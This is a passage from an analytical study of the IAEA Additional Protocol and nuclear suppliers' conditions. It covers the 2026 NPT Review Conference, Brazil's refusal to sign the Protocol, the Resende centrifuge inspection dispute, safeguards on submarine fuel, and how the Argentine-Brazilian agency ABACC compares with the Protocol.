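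The objectors' best textual argument rests on the promise of the "fullest possible exchange", which binds every party and would mean nothing if a supplier could refuse any sale for any reason. But the promise names no items, quantities or prices. It probably makes most sense to read it as a duty of good faith, under which suppliers may set conditions that serve non-proliferation but may not use non-proliferation as an excuse to keep a competitor out of the market. Requiring the Protocol passes this test fairly easily, because a buyer can choose to adopt it. President Bush's proposed ban on selling enrichment equipment to countries without a working plant would have had more trouble, since a newcomer could have done nothing to qualify.

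The remaining complaint is that making the Protocol a condition of trade turns a choice into a duty. This is legally wrong, because a state that refuses the Protocol remains a member in good standing and loses only a seller. But the complaint is much stronger against a rule shared by all exporters than against one government's policy. If only Australia requires the Protocol, a buyer can go to Kazakhstan or Canada, so long as they require less. If every exporter requires it, a country that imports its fuel can refuse the Protocol only by going without fuel. Its choice is then largely theoretical, even though its legal duties have not changed.

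The parties have never agreed on when a condition goes too far. Their 2010 action plan calls on them to eliminate "undue constraints inconsistent with the Treaty" on nuclear transfers but does not say what would count as one. The first draft of the 2026 document contained similar words about supply arrangements, and the Arab Group and Indonesia supported the idea. Cameroon wanted a guarantee that no export-control rule would restrict the treaty's rights. Denmark asked to delete the reference because it considered "undue" subjective, and Britain and France denied that export controls hinder peaceful use at all. Argentina, which has no Protocol itself but was chairing the Nuclear Suppliers Group, took the exporters' side. It said the group's guidelines help states exercise their right by giving governments and companies a predictable framework.

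### Is the condition fair?

A state can support the Protocol and still object to suppliers requiring it. Hiroshima for Global Peace lists Indonesia among the countries that consider the Protocol an integral part of the safeguards system, yet Indonesia told the 2026 conference that supply arrangements must not impose "undue or discriminatory restrictions". South Africa has a Protocol and would like every state to conclude one, as long as doing so remains voluntary.

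Many objectors cite the double standard of the nuclear-armed states, but Kassenova (2016), in *Brazil, Argentina, and the Politics of Global Nonproliferation and Nuclear Safeguards*, doubts that this is the main worry, at least for Brazil and Argentina. She thinks they are more concerned that developing countries' access to technology could become "hostage" to rich countries' non-proliferation goals. They remember the 1970s and 1980s, when the United States pressed suppliers to limit nuclear cooperation. She also writes that most developing countries see the spread of nuclear weapons as a remote danger compared with crime, arms smuggling or economic instability. The condition therefore means that these countries must accept more inspection to reduce a risk that mainly worries others.

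Egypt objects that Israel has stayed outside the treaty. In 1995, the parties extended the treaty indefinitely and adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. No such zone exists, and refusing further commitments is one of the few means of pressure Egypt has. This is a reasonable political position but a weak legal argument against a supplier, because nothing in Article III makes one state's safeguards depend on what its neighbour accepts.

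The treatment of India is the objectors' best example. Kassenova warned that admitting India to the Nuclear Suppliers Group without conditions would show that a country can benefit from nuclear trade without joining the treaty, and would deepen cynicism about the whole system. The 2008 waiver already raises the same problem, because a supplier that uses it to sell to India but refuses a treaty member that lacks a Protocol is asking more of a state that gave up nuclear weapons than of one that built them.

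Proponents have a fairness argument too. Japan told the 2026 conference that assurance about undeclared activities gives states the confidence to cooperate, and it offered to help governments that struggle to implement their Protocols. One could add that a buyer without a Protocol gets the same reactor or fuel as its competitors while avoiding the declarations and visits they have accepted. Both points are good, but they support a condition that applies to every buyer, and suppliers have so far made exceptions.

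### What the conferences wrote in 2010, 2022 and 2026

The 2010 conference was the last to agree on a substantive outcome. Its action plan encourages states to conclude Protocols and bring them into force "as soon as possible", and to apply them provisionally in the meantime. For suppliers, it offers only the vague advice in Action 37. The conference's president also issued a separate review of the treaty's operation on his own responsibility, which notes that concluding a Protocol is a state's sovereign decision.

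The 2022 draft repeated that concluding a Protocol is "the sovereign decision of any State" but that a Protocol in force is a legal obligation, and it encouraged the remaining states to conclude one. Russia blocked the document because it referred to Russia's occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, so the conference never adopted this wording.

Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese ambassador who presided over the 2026 conference, circulated a first draft on 6 May. Paragraph 12 again called the decision to conclude a Protocol sovereign, and described the comprehensive safeguards agreement and the Protocol together as an enhanced standard of verification. Paragraph 13 urged states to conclude Protocols. Japan said that both paragraphs were in line with the 2010 document and the 2022 draft, and Malaysia accepted both as they stood.

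Brazil wanted "voluntary" added after "sovereign", and both Brazil and Saudi Arabia asked to delete paragraph 13. The Arab Group jointly took a milder position, proposing to keep the encouragement but put the call for comprehensive agreements before it. Argentina suspected that "as soon as possible" set a deadline, although the parties had accepted the same words in 2010.

The word "standard" was the most disputed. The IAEA's General Conference has applied it only to states that have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, saying that the two together represent the enhanced verification standard "for that State". Australia, Canada, Japan, Norway and Sweden dropped or loosened that limit and spoke of the "current" or "modern" verification standard. Argentina said it could not support this. Saudi Arabia objected even to the draft's wording, which it thought might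 imply that the NPT expects more than a comprehensive agreement. Suppliers can already demand the Protocol as a condition of trade. If all the treaty's members had declared it the standard, a supplier could have presented its demand as their common view, and a buyer would have found it harder to call the demand an imposition.

The conference ended without settling the point. Viet cut the operative text from 93 paragraphs to 45 between the third and fourth drafts (Elbahtimy 2026, *One Day To Go*). On 22 May he announced that there was no consensus and did not put the final draft forward. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball 2026), the main obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on language faulting Iran, and Iran rejected it. *The 11th NPT Review Conference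 ends with a whimper* (Goodman 2026) describes a deadlock over a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. Viet mentioned difficulties with more than one section, but neither he nor the diplomats whom Flatoff and Kimball interviewed named the Protocol among the causes of the failure.

The European Union, which attended as an observer, said the language on safeguards could have been stronger, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The parties will not hold another review conference until 2031, so both sides will go on quoting the 2010 text until at least then.

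## Brazil's refusal

Brazil has never signed an Additional Protocol, and it asked the 2026 conference to call the Protocol "voluntary" as well as sovereign. For about ten years after the IAEA's Board approved the Model Protocol, Brazil was undecided. Its ministries disagreed, and its diplomats told other governments they were still considering the matter. Refusal became settled policy in 2008, after a dispute over an enrichment plant and a shift of influence from the foreign ministry to the defence ministry.

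### The road to the treaty

Brazil took part in the NPT negotiations in 1968 but stayed out of the treaty, which it considered discriminatory. In 1971 it obtained its first power reactor, Angra-1, from the American company Westinghouse. In 1975 it signed a much larger agreement with West Germany for two reactors, with plans for six more and for plants to enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel. The United States could not stop the deal, but it persuaded West Germany to require safeguards on the technology it transferred. In 1978 the US Congress made comprehensive safeguards a condition of significant nuclear exports, which ended American supply to Brazil. *Brazil as Litmus Test*, an article by Squassoni and Fite, who both worked for Congress when they wrote it, reports that the German enrichment method proved unworkable.

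In 1979 Brazil's military government began a secret nuclear programme outside safeguards. The navy developed centrifuges, the army worked on a graphite reactor that would have suited plutonium production, and the air force tried to enrich uranium with lasers. Accounts differ on the programme's purpose. José Sarney, who became president when civilian rule returned in 1985, confirmed in 2005 that the military had sought nuclear weapons. *Diplomacia Nuclear e Inserção Internacional* (Costa, 2025), a dissertation on Brazilian and Argentine nuclear diplomacy, reports that recent research has found no evidence of concrete efforts to build a weapon.

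Brazil's 1988 constitution restricted all nuclear activity to peaceful purposes, and in 1990 President Fernando Collor closed a secret test shaft at an air force base. The next year Brazil and Argentina agreed to inspect each other's facilities through a joint agency, ABACC. The Quadripartite Agreement, which brought in the IAEA, took effect in March 1994. Brazil joined the NPT in September 1998.

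Squassoni and Fite argue that Brazil joined on the assumption that it would keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, could go on expanding its nuclear industry, and would accept no safeguards beyond those in the Quadripartite Agreement and the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which makes Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Celso Amorim, the foreign minister, said in 2004 that Brazil had "accepted the package deal".

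The timing weakens this argument a little. The Board approved the Model Protocol in May 1997, sixteen months before Brazil joined the treaty, and Brazil had helped negotiate it. According to Costa, the committee that drafted the text followed an earlier Brazilian proposal. Brazil, Germany and Japan pressed for broad changes, while the United States wanted only technical adjustments. Brazil did not get everything it asked for, but the final text was less intrusive than the draft. So the Protocol can hardly have surprised Brazil. But it was voluntary, and Brazil could reasonably expect it to stay that way.

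### What Brazil hid at Resende

Brazil's commercial enrichment plant is at Resende, about 100 kilometres from Rio de Janeiro. In 2000 the state fuel company, Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil (INB), contracted the navy to build it with centrifuges the navy had designed. The centrifuges are linked in groups called cascades, which pass uranium gas from one machine to the next and enrich it a little more each time.

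IAEA inspectors visited the plant in early 2004, before it opened. The news agency ANBA reported that, according to a Brazilian ministry, the centrifuge area was the only place they could not enter in February and March. In April officials again kept them from seeing many of the centrifuge components and let them monitor only the uranium arriving and leaving, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection*.

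The Agency wanted to see the whole cascade hall, as it did at similar plants elsewhere. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material if the operator connects the cascades differently or feeds enriched uranium through them again. At plants that enrich to no more than 5%, inspectors therefore make occasional unannounced visits to the cascades to look for higher enrichment. Brazil reportedly feared its staff would have only two hours to cover the parts it considered secret, chiefly the bearings that support the spinning rotor. Brazil said its design used two magnetic bearings where others used one, and that this gave it a significant commercial advantage.

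In October, Brazil let inspectors see the pipes and valves but kept the other components behind panels. The inspectors returned in November, and on the 25th Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, announced an agreement in principle. He said it would allow "credible inspections" while respecting Brazil's need to protect "commercial sensitivity inside the facility", according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil could cover the bearings in the first of the plant's four modules but had to redesign the casings for the others. The Agency also planned extra surveillance where uranium gas enters and leaves the cascades.

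Measurements at those points let inspectors check how much uranium goes in, how much comes out and how far the plant has enriched it, without seeing the machines themselves. The visible pipes help them notice if someone has reconnected the machines. But critics of centrifuge safeguards point out that the Agency does not verify how much each machine can enrich. An operator could understate the plant's capacity and use the rest to enrich undeclared uranium. Covering the machines probably makes this harder to detect.

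Brazil had declared the plant, so the dispute fell under its ordinary safeguards agreement, not the Additional Protocol. The Protocol would have mattered more for the workshops that made the centrifuges. The American ambassador reported that Brazil's defence minister, José Viegas, had confused the inspection dispute with the Protocol in a telephone call. Amorim linked the two deliberately. Marra (2004), in *Amorim*, reported for the state news agency that Amorim said Brazil would delay signing the Protocol because it did not want to reveal its technological advances at that moment. Amorim also hinted that an agreement on the inspections would clear the way for the Protocol, but Brazil still did not sign after reaching one.

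Brazil faced few consequences for refusing. In October 2004 President Bush's secretary of state, Colin Powell, visited Brazil and said he was confident that its programme was peaceful. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), an American research institute, called Brazil the most striking case of Bush not applying the policies he had announced in his February speech on nuclear trade. According to Costa, however, Washington pressed Brazil harder to sign after the Resende dispute. Some analysts warned that states with more dangerous intentions would demand the same terms, which Powell denied.

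### How delay became policy

Costa reconstructs the decision from Brazilian archives, interviews and leaked American cables. Consultations began in 1999 among the foreign ministry, the nuclear regulator, the navy, the intelligence agency and the state nuclear companies. The foreign and defence ministries did not take up the question at a high level until September 2005.

Many of the officials who knew the subject best were willing to sign. In 2008 the heads of the nuclear regulator and INB, and a senior ABACC official, told an American ambassador that their institutions had found no major technical difficulty with the Protocol. The remaining obstacles were political. Santiago Mourão, who ran the foreign ministry's disarmament division, favoured signing. Admiral Othon Pinheiro, who had led the navy's enrichment programme, recalled that Amorim also favoured it and told President Luiz Inácio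 Lula da Silva that most countries supported the Protocol and Brazil had no reason to go against them.

The navy disagreed, and it gained a powerful ally when Nelson Jobim became defence minister in 2007. At a meeting in 2008, the foreign ministry recommended that Lula sign, and Jobim asked him to hear Admiral Pinheiro as well. Pinheiro argued that inspections of non-nuclear sites would compromise Brazil's sovereignty, and he says that this persuaded Lula. Pinheiro may overstate his own influence, but Mourão, who had been on the losing side, confirmed his account to an American diplomat in April 2009.

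The government set out its refusal in the National Defence Strategy of 2008. In Costa's summary, Brazil would accept new control instruments only if the nuclear powers took significant steps towards reducing their arsenals, as they had agreed in the NPT. This condition leaves Brazil to decide what counts as significant. The strategy also made nuclear technology one of three priority sectors for national security, alongside space and cyber.

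Jobim then took firmer control of nuclear policy. He told the American ambassador to discuss nuclear matters only with him. When he learned that the foreign ministry was helping the IAEA question an army scientist who had written a book on how a nuclear warhead works, he overruled the ministry.

Pinheiro offered the Americans a substitute for the Protocol, in which sensors outside Brazil's non-nuclear buildings would detect any radioactive material inside. The Americans showed some interest and then rejected the idea. The sensors would have left a large gap, because they could not have detected a workshop that made centrifuge parts but held no uranium.

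Presidents Dilma Rousseff and Michel Temer kept to the same broad approach. At the 2026 review conference, Brazil (2026) repeated that non-proliferation cannot advance without disarmament, and that the treaty requires only a comprehensive safeguards agreement. On that reading, Brazil would have no duty to sign the Additional Protocol even if the nuclear powers disarmed.

### Fuel for a submarine

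The navy has wanted a nuclear-powered submarine since the 1970s, and its secret enrichment work was partly meant to fuel one. Lula revived the project in 2008, partly because Brazil had found large oil reserves off its coast. Only nuclear-armed countries operate such submarines so far. Brazil and Australia are the first countries without nuclear weapons to seek them, according to *Aplicação de Procedimentos Especiais de Salvaguardas* (2024), an article in a Brazilian naval journal.

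The NPT bans nuclear weapons but not military reactors. The IAEA's model comprehensive agreement therefore lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards while using it for a permitted military purpose, such as propulsion. A government could exploit this by claiming that enriched uranium was in use at sea while using it for something else.

Brazil's Quadripartite Agreement is stricter. Article 13 requires Brazil to agree "special procedures" with the IAEA for submarine fuel, rather than simply ending safeguards on it, and these procedures apply only while the fuel is in use for propulsion. In principle, inspectors could measure the fuel before the navy loads it and again after it comes out, and rely on seals in between. But the quantity and composition of the fuel can reveal how the reactor performs. No non-nuclear-weapon state has negotiated such procedures, so Brazil and the IAEA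 have no model to follow.

Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to begin talks, according to IAEA (2024), and sent a first proposal in May 2022, according to a working paper by Brazil (2022). It then consulted regularly with the IAEA and ABACC, whose senior officials visited the relevant facilities. In May 2026 Brazil reported progress but no finished arrangement. It says that the submarine will carry conventional weapons and run on low-enriched uranium, which cannot fuel a bomb without further enrichment.

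Time is getting shorter, because Article 13 also covers prototypes. In August 2026 Lula attended the start of assembly of the nuclear section of Labgene, the navy's land-based prototype reactor at Iperó, near São Paulo.

The navy would have reasons to oppose the Protocol even if the arrangement were completed. Article 13 deals with the fuel, but the Protocol also covers much of the work around it. Brazil would have to declare its reactor research, describe the Iperó site and list the workshops that make centrifuge rotors, control rods or zirconium tubes for reactor fuel. Inspectors already at Iperó could ask to see other buildings there at short notice. Brazil would not have to list workshops that make hulls, weapons or sonar, so the Protocol would reveal much more about the submarine's reactor than about the rest of the submarine.

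Managed access would only partly help Brazil, because the Model Protocol does not list military secrets in general among the grounds for it. Brazilian officials suggested in 2004 that any Protocol they signed would exclude matters of national security, as the American one does, but the IAEA does not offer that option to states with comprehensive agreements. The limited protection for military secrets is probably the navy's most serious practical objection, though Brazilian diplomats seldom make it their main argument.

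### Brazil's reasons and the replies

Brazil's official reason for refusing the protocol is disarmament. It has pressed the nuclear powers to disarm for decades, first with the New Agenda Coalition, a group of non-nuclear states it helped found in 1998, and later as a leading supporter of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. In 2026 it pointed to threatening nuclear rhetoric, the expansion of nuclear sharing and a renewed reliance on deterrence.

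The complaint is fair, but it does not explain Brazil's decisions very well. In 2010 the United States and Russia signed the New START treaty, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons, and Brazil's position did not change. Brazil's disarmament diplomats had recommended signing the Protocol in 2008, but by Pinheiro's account his argument about intrusive inspections decided the matter. This fits the view of Kassenova, a Carnegie researcher, that Brazil cares more about access to technology than about disarmament. The refusal also puts little pressure on the nuclear powers, because they lose little by it. Brazil's neighbours, meanwhile, lose some assurance about the most advanced nuclear programme in the region.

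Officials have cited industrial secrecy mainly in connection with Resende. Brazil said its centrifuges had taken twenty years of research and cost one billion dollars, according to MercoPress' *IAEA and Brazil agree on atomic inspection* (2004). The IAEA accepted that Brazil had something worth protecting, but the secret may have been less valuable than Brazil claimed. Some critics said Urenco, a European enrichment company, had tried a bearing similar to Brazil's and dropped it because it was inefficient. Outsiders could not settle the question because the secrecy kept them from measuring the plant's efficiency.

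The Protocol need not expose such secrets. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have Protocols and also operate centrifuge plants. INB, which runs the Resende plant, was among the institutions that found no major technical difficulty with the Protocol.

In October 2004 *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, from the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks the spread of weapons technology, offered a more awkward explanation, that Brazil was more likely hiding where the design came from. In 1996 Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German company that developed centrifuges for Urenco. German prosecutors wanted him for selling centrifuge blueprints to Iraq, and the group cited evidence that he and other experts had helped Brazil too. Inspectors who saw the machines might have recognised the design. Brazil's science minister insisted that the technology was "100 percent Brazilian".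 The evidence is circumstantial. If the suspicion was right, Brazil had a reason to hide the machines that was unrelated to competitors, but this would not show that it wanted a bomb.

The argument from autonomy has much better historical support. In the early 1970s the United States announced that it would soon stop taking new orders for enriched uranium. It then tried to block the West German deal, and later cut off its own supply to Brazil. It also held back powerful computers that Brazil's state oil company had ordered. These measures helped persuade the military that it could rely only on technology made in Brazil, which led the navy to develop its own centrifuges. This distrust lasted well into Lula's presidency. In 2009 Brazil opposed proposals for an international fuel bank because it suspected the bank would preserve the producers' monopoly and give them a means of pressure.

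Brazil could accept the Protocol and still enrich uranium, so it does not follow that Brazil should refuse it. The United States cut off supply because Brazil would not accept comprehensive safeguards, so the episode shows the risk of refusing inspection as clearly as the risk of depending on foreign suppliers. Brazil has reason to worry about refusal again. During the talks in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it feared that making the Protocol a condition of supply would limit its access to nuclear goods. Squassoni and Fite expected Resende to meet only about 60% of the needs of Brazil's two reactors by 2010.

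Brazil's best argument for refusing is that suppliers tend to follow one condition with another. They demanded comprehensive safeguards, and once Brazil had accepted those, some suppliers wanted the Protocol too. Signing it would not guarantee an end to the demands, especially as suppliers had waived their own rules for India.

National standing is harder to document as a motive, because governments rarely give it as a reason. Squassoni and Fite thought prestige was a prime motive for Brazil's fuel cycle, and described a long-standing Brazilian belief that advanced civil nuclear technology is a mark of a developed country. Costa connects the refusal to Lula's wider effort to make Brazil an independent power with a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. On this view, accepting more inspection while the permanent members keep their weapons would confirm Brazil's lower rank.

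But Japan and Germany have Protocols and advanced nuclear industries, and neither seems to have lost standing by signing. Brazil's refusal has probably damaged its reputation, especially when combined with its leaders' remarks. José Alencar, Lula's vice-president, said Brazil could not give up the scientific knowledge that leads to the atomic bomb. Costa writes that such statements fed foreign suspicion throughout the decade.

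The question of a Brazilian bomb came up again before the October 2026 presidential election. Renan Santos, the Missão party's candidate, told TV Globo on 26 August that Brazil would have to discuss having atomic bombs if it wanted to sit at the table with the United States, Russia and China. He did not think it could have them within ten years, but wanted to begin the research, Correio Braziliense reported. Lula, who was seeking re-election, promised money to finish the submarine. He had said in March that South America was a region of peace where nobody had a nuclear bomb. Carlo Patti, a historian of the Brazilian programme, thinks Brazil never built a bomb because it never faced a serious outside threat.

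Both the constitution and the NPT forbid what Santos proposed. His candidacy is still relevant to the Protocol, because outsiders need assurance about Brazil's future governments as well as its present one. A president who wanted to begin weapons research secretly would start at undeclared sites, where ordinary inspections give the least assurance. The campaign also shows why signing would be politically difficult in Brazil. Lula was presenting the submarine to voters as a matter of sovereignty, and under a Protocol inspectors could have asked to enter the buildings around its reactor at Iperó.

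## The Argentine-Brazilian inspection agency as a substitute

Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants through ABACC, an agency they created in 1991. IAEA inspectors visit Brazil's plants too. According to Jonas and colleagues, Brazil has argued that mutual inspection gives more assurance than a comprehensive safeguards agreement alone, and has cited this as a reason not to sign the Additional Protocol. The Nuclear Suppliers Group partly accepted the argument in 2011, when it let a regional arrangement substitute for the Protocol in sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology.

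### How two rivals came to inspect each other

In the 1970s Argentina and Brazil had the most advanced nuclear programmes in Latin America, and their military governments distrusted each other. They competed for influence over their smaller neighbours and quarrelled over dams on the Paraná river until 1979. Both refused to join the NPT, and both kept their most sensitive work outside safeguards. While Brazil's navy was developing centrifuges to enrich uranium, Argentina was secretly building a gaseous diffusion plant for the same purpose at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia.

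Argentina and Brazil also both resented exporters' controls, which they saw as a way of keeping developing countries out of the industry. The American law that ended supply to Brazil in 1978 applied to Argentina as well. In May 1980 the two governments signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. When Argentina announced in November 1983 that it could enrich uranium, it sent Brazil a note about the announcement. Brazil did the same for Argentina in 1987.

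Civilian rule returned to Argentina in 1983 and to Brazil in 1985. That November Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney met at Foz do Iguaçu, on the border, and set up a joint working group on nuclear policy, which met seven times in three years. The presidents also began to show each other plants outside IAEA safeguards. Sarney toured Pilcaniyeu in July 1987. In April 1988 Alfonsín went to Iperó, where Brazil's navy had its centrifuges, and that November Sarney visited Argentina's reprocessing laboratory at Ezeiza.

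These visits were not inspections, since nobody measured the uranium or checked the records. Brazil's air force also still had the test shaft that President Collor would close in 1990. But each president had let a rival see work he could have kept hidden, which made it easier to propose regular checks.

In November 1990 Collor and Carlos Menem, Alfonsín's successor, agreed on a common accounting system for all nuclear material in both countries, and on talks with the IAEA. They signed the treaty that created ABACC on 18 July 1991, and it came into force on 12 December, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The treaty also banned "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which both countries had earlier claimed the right to carry out. The idea of regional inspection was much older, and *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025), a history of the agency's creation, begins its account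 in 1967.

On 13 December 1991, a day after the bilateral treaty took effect, Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement. It came into force on 4 March 1994, according to the nuclear news site ENULA. The agreement covers all nuclear material in both countries and serves as their comprehensive safeguards agreement under the NPT, which Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

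It is hard to say how much the exporters' pressure contributed. Argentina's foreign ministry expected joining the NPT to improve its access to technology, and both governments accepted full safeguards four months before the Nuclear Suppliers Group made them a general condition of sale. But the pressure of the 1970s had pushed Brazil towards secret work, and the mutual visits began while both countries were still refusing to join the NPT. Civilian rule and the wish for closer economic ties probably mattered at least as much.

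Argentina and Brazil designed ABACC to reassure each other that neither was diverting declared material to a bomb. The Model Protocol, which focuses on undeclared work, came almost six years later. These dates matter for the later argument about whether the two are equivalent.

### How ABACC works

A commission of four, two from each country, sets ABACC's policy. A secretariat of twelve, six Argentines and six Brazilians, runs the agency from Rio de Janeiro with eleven administrative and support staff. The two most senior officers, one from each country, swap the posts of secretary and deputy each year.

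The method is the same as in ordinary safeguards, except that the national authorities pass the plant operators' accounts to ABACC, which applies the same rules in both countries and reports to the IAEA. Inspectors check the accounts and also visit plants to confirm that the buildings and equipment still match the designs the state submitted.

ABACC has no full-time inspectors. Each government nominates people who work in its own nuclear industry, and the secretariat calls them up for particular missions. Inspectors visit only the other country's facilities. In 2024 ABACC had 100 inspectors available, 53 of them Brazilian, and used 55 of the 100.

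According to ABACC, people who work in the industry can inspect more effectively. Someone who handles fuel at home should know which valves and records matter. The inspectors also come from a country that would have most to fear from a neighbour's bomb. But they know that colleagues from the other side will soon visit their own employers, which could make them reluctant to cause trouble. Nothing in ABACC's record suggests that this has happened, but the risk is one reason to want a third party present.

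The IAEA is that third party. Its inspectors usually work alongside ABACC's, and the two agencies share some equipment and software for auditing accounts. ABACC's inspectors coordinate the joint visits, but the IAEA must still confirm for itself that the material is where it should be. A Liaison Committee of the four parties supervises the arrangement. It last met on 3 November 2026 in Rio de Janeiro, according to ABACC.

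In 2024 ABACC carried out 112 inspections and 61 design checks at 75 facilities, 50 of them in Argentina and 25 in Brazil. Brazil accounted for 387 of the 543 inspector-days, although it has half as many facilities, because more than half of Argentina's sites are laboratories, storage sites and other small installations. The Brazilian total also includes an unusual period from April to September, when inspectors were at the Angra 2 power reactor almost continuously while its operator moved used fuel into dry storage.

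Seventeen of the year's visits were unannounced, fifteen of them in Brazil. Brazil's enrichment plants, where surprise visits matter most, probably explain most of the difference. ABACC also makes random visits at short notice. Over the year, its inspectors collected 49 samples of nuclear material and 56 environmental samples. At one enrichment plant, they sampled uranium gas by trapping it in alumina pellets, the first use of this ABACC-developed method in a routine inspection.

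ABACC found no evidence that either country had broken its commitments. In 2025 it carried out 119 inspections, again at 75 facilities.

Relations with inspectors at Resende, where Brazil covered its centrifuges in 2004, now seem routine. ABACC reports that in December 2025 six of its inspectors and six from the IAEA trained together on the procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants, and did part of the practical work at Resende.

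### What ABACC can see and what the Protocol would add

ABACC strengthens verification at declared plants, where a second group of inspectors, with a separate interest in the result, checks the same material. It does much less elsewhere, because the common system covers nuclear material and the Quadripartite Agreement largely follows the IAEA's ordinary model. The table compares inspectors' powers in Argentina and Brazil with their powers in a state that has both a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol.

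| | Argentina and Brazil today | A state with the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Declared plants | ABACC and the IAEA both inspect | The IAEA inspects, in some regions with a regional agency |
| Other buildings on a nuclear site | No general right to enter if they hold no nuclear material | The state describes every building, and inspectors may ask to enter |
| Sites the state has not declared | Only through a special inspection | The IAEA may ask to take environmental samples, and to look around if they do not settle the question |
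| Fuel-cycle research without nuclear material | The state need not declare it | The state declares it, and inspectors may visit to resolve a question |
| Workshops that make centrifuge parts | The state need not declare them | The state declares their location and output, and inspectors may visit to resolve a question |
| Exports of nuclear equipment | The safeguards agreement covers nuclear material, not machines | The state reports listed items each quarter |
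| Short notice | Unannounced and random visits, at declared plants | The same, and 24 hours' or sometimes two hours' notice for other places |
| Environmental samples | At declared plants | Also at other places on the site, declared workshops and laboratories, and undeclared sites |

ABACC has gaps in the same part of the table as ordinary IAEA safeguards. Neither would detect a workshop that makes rotor tubes but has never held uranium, like the imaginary one described earlier. ABACC's random visits and particle analysis would not help, because inspectors can use them only at places they already have a right to enter.

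Hibbs writes that under a Protocol, Brazil would have to disclose any stocks of high-level radioactive waste, which would show how much undeclared material it had processed in earlier decades. He counts this among Brazil's reasons for refusing a Protocol. Under the present agreements, neither ABACC nor the IAEA has a comparable way to reconstruct Brazil's secret nuclear programme.

Advocates of ABACC can answer that neighbours notice things that no right of access would reveal. Argentine and Brazilian engineers have worked together for more than thirty years, and a large secret project would need specialists whose absence colleagues might notice. Jonas and colleagues partly agree, writing that the arrangements address undeclared activities only indirectly, through the confidence the two parties have gained in each other.

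But that confidence is between Argentina and Brazil. An exporter in Europe or a government in Africa can't inspect anything through ABACC, and has to take Argentina's trust in Brazil as evidence that Brazil is complying. Trust between the two countries was growing in 1987 and 1988, while Brazil's air force still had its test shaft. Argentina might also hesitate to make a suspicion public, because the accusation could destroy an agency it values and harm its most important trading relationship. The IAEA has no such relationship to protect, although it would need something specific to justify a special inspection.

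### Does the suppliers' rule make them equivalent?

Brazil's foreign ministry presented the Nuclear Suppliers Group's new guidelines of June 2011 as a victory. In a statement reproduced in ABACC's *Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) recognizes the Quadripartite Agreement as an alternative criterion*, the ministry said that the group had begun to recognise the Quadripartite Agreement as an "alternative criterion" to the Additional Protocol. It expected the decision to give Brazil greater access to technology for its nuclear programme.

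As a description of who may buy, this is correct, though the passages that ABACC reproduced leave out the disputed words "pending this".

Jonas and colleagues say that the two arrangements are not equivalent, a question the ministry's phrase leaves open. By their account, the group accepted that mutual inspection gives more assurance than IAEA comprehensive safeguards alone, but not that it was as strong as the Protocol. They add that neither Brazil nor Argentina describes the Quadripartite Agreement as a replacement for the Protocol. The two countries claim only that the extra assurance should be enough for any outsider, which is a more modest claim than ABACC's headline makes.

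Hibbs's harsher criticism was of the 2008 draft, and the final text dropped the wording he objected to. But he also feared that any such exception would keep the Protocol from becoming the general standard, and that worry still applies. A government that wants to avoid the Protocol can point out that the main exporters accepted something less from two members of their own group.

The best defence of the exception is that the guidelines regulate exports, and an enrichment plant bought from abroad would be declared and inspected by both ABACC and the IAEA. Their inspectors would be well placed to detect misuse. Exporters also worry that the buyer will learn from the plant and build a second one in secret. The Protocol would help address that risk in a way ABACC would not, but the risk is smaller with Argentina and Brazil because they already had the technology. This reasoning justifies an exception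 for these two countries much better than it justifies a general rule that regional inspection is enough.

Argentina and Brazil could narrow the gap without signing a Protocol. Hibbs notes that neither ABACC's agreement with the IAEA nor the common system prevents ABACC from taking on features of the Protocol, if both governments agree. ABACC's inspectors could then visit centrifuge workshops and research laboratories. Brazil would reveal its secrets to Argentine inspectors rather than to an international staff drawn partly from countries with competing enrichment companies.

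Such a reform would meet some of Brazil's objections about secrecy, but it would not by itself qualify the two countries for the IAEA's broader conclusion. Unless ABACC shared what it found, other governments would know little more than they do now. Neither country has adopted the idea.

No other region has copied ABACC either. Euratom also inspects alongside the IAEA, but it is decades older and covers a whole bloc of states. The closest attempt came at almost the same time as ABACC, when North and South Korea agreed in January 1992 to inspect each other through a joint commission. They could not agree on the rules, and no inspection took place. The suppliers' 2011 decision had prompted no new attempt a year later.

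Outsiders have nonetheless admired ABACC. A UN General Assembly committee has recognised its contribution by consensus, and delegates to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2024 plenary visited it. In 2025, Tropepi and Danese, the Argentine and Brazilian ambassadors to the UN, wrote jointly to ask that the Assembly circulate a memorandum on the agency.

No other states have copied ABACC, probably because of how it came about. Argentina and Brazil had similar programmes and similar secrets, so each gained about as much from inspecting the other as it lost by being inspected. They also had six years of visits and joint meetings before they signed anything binding. Few other pairs of neighbours are in that position. In the Middle East, for instance, Israel has nuclear weapons that it does not acknowledge, and its neighbours have much less to reveal in exchange. A state that only wants to avoid the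 Protocol could sign it more quickly than it could build such an agency.

### Argentina turns towards Washington

Argentina has relied on the same exception as Brazil. Hibbs found in 2010 that it had given little explanation for refusing the Protocol, while Brazilian officials had given many reasons. Argentina has no submarine project comparable to Brazil's and no defence strategy that ties the Protocol to disarmament. Solidarity with Brazil is the most likely reason for its refusal, though Argentina seldom says so.

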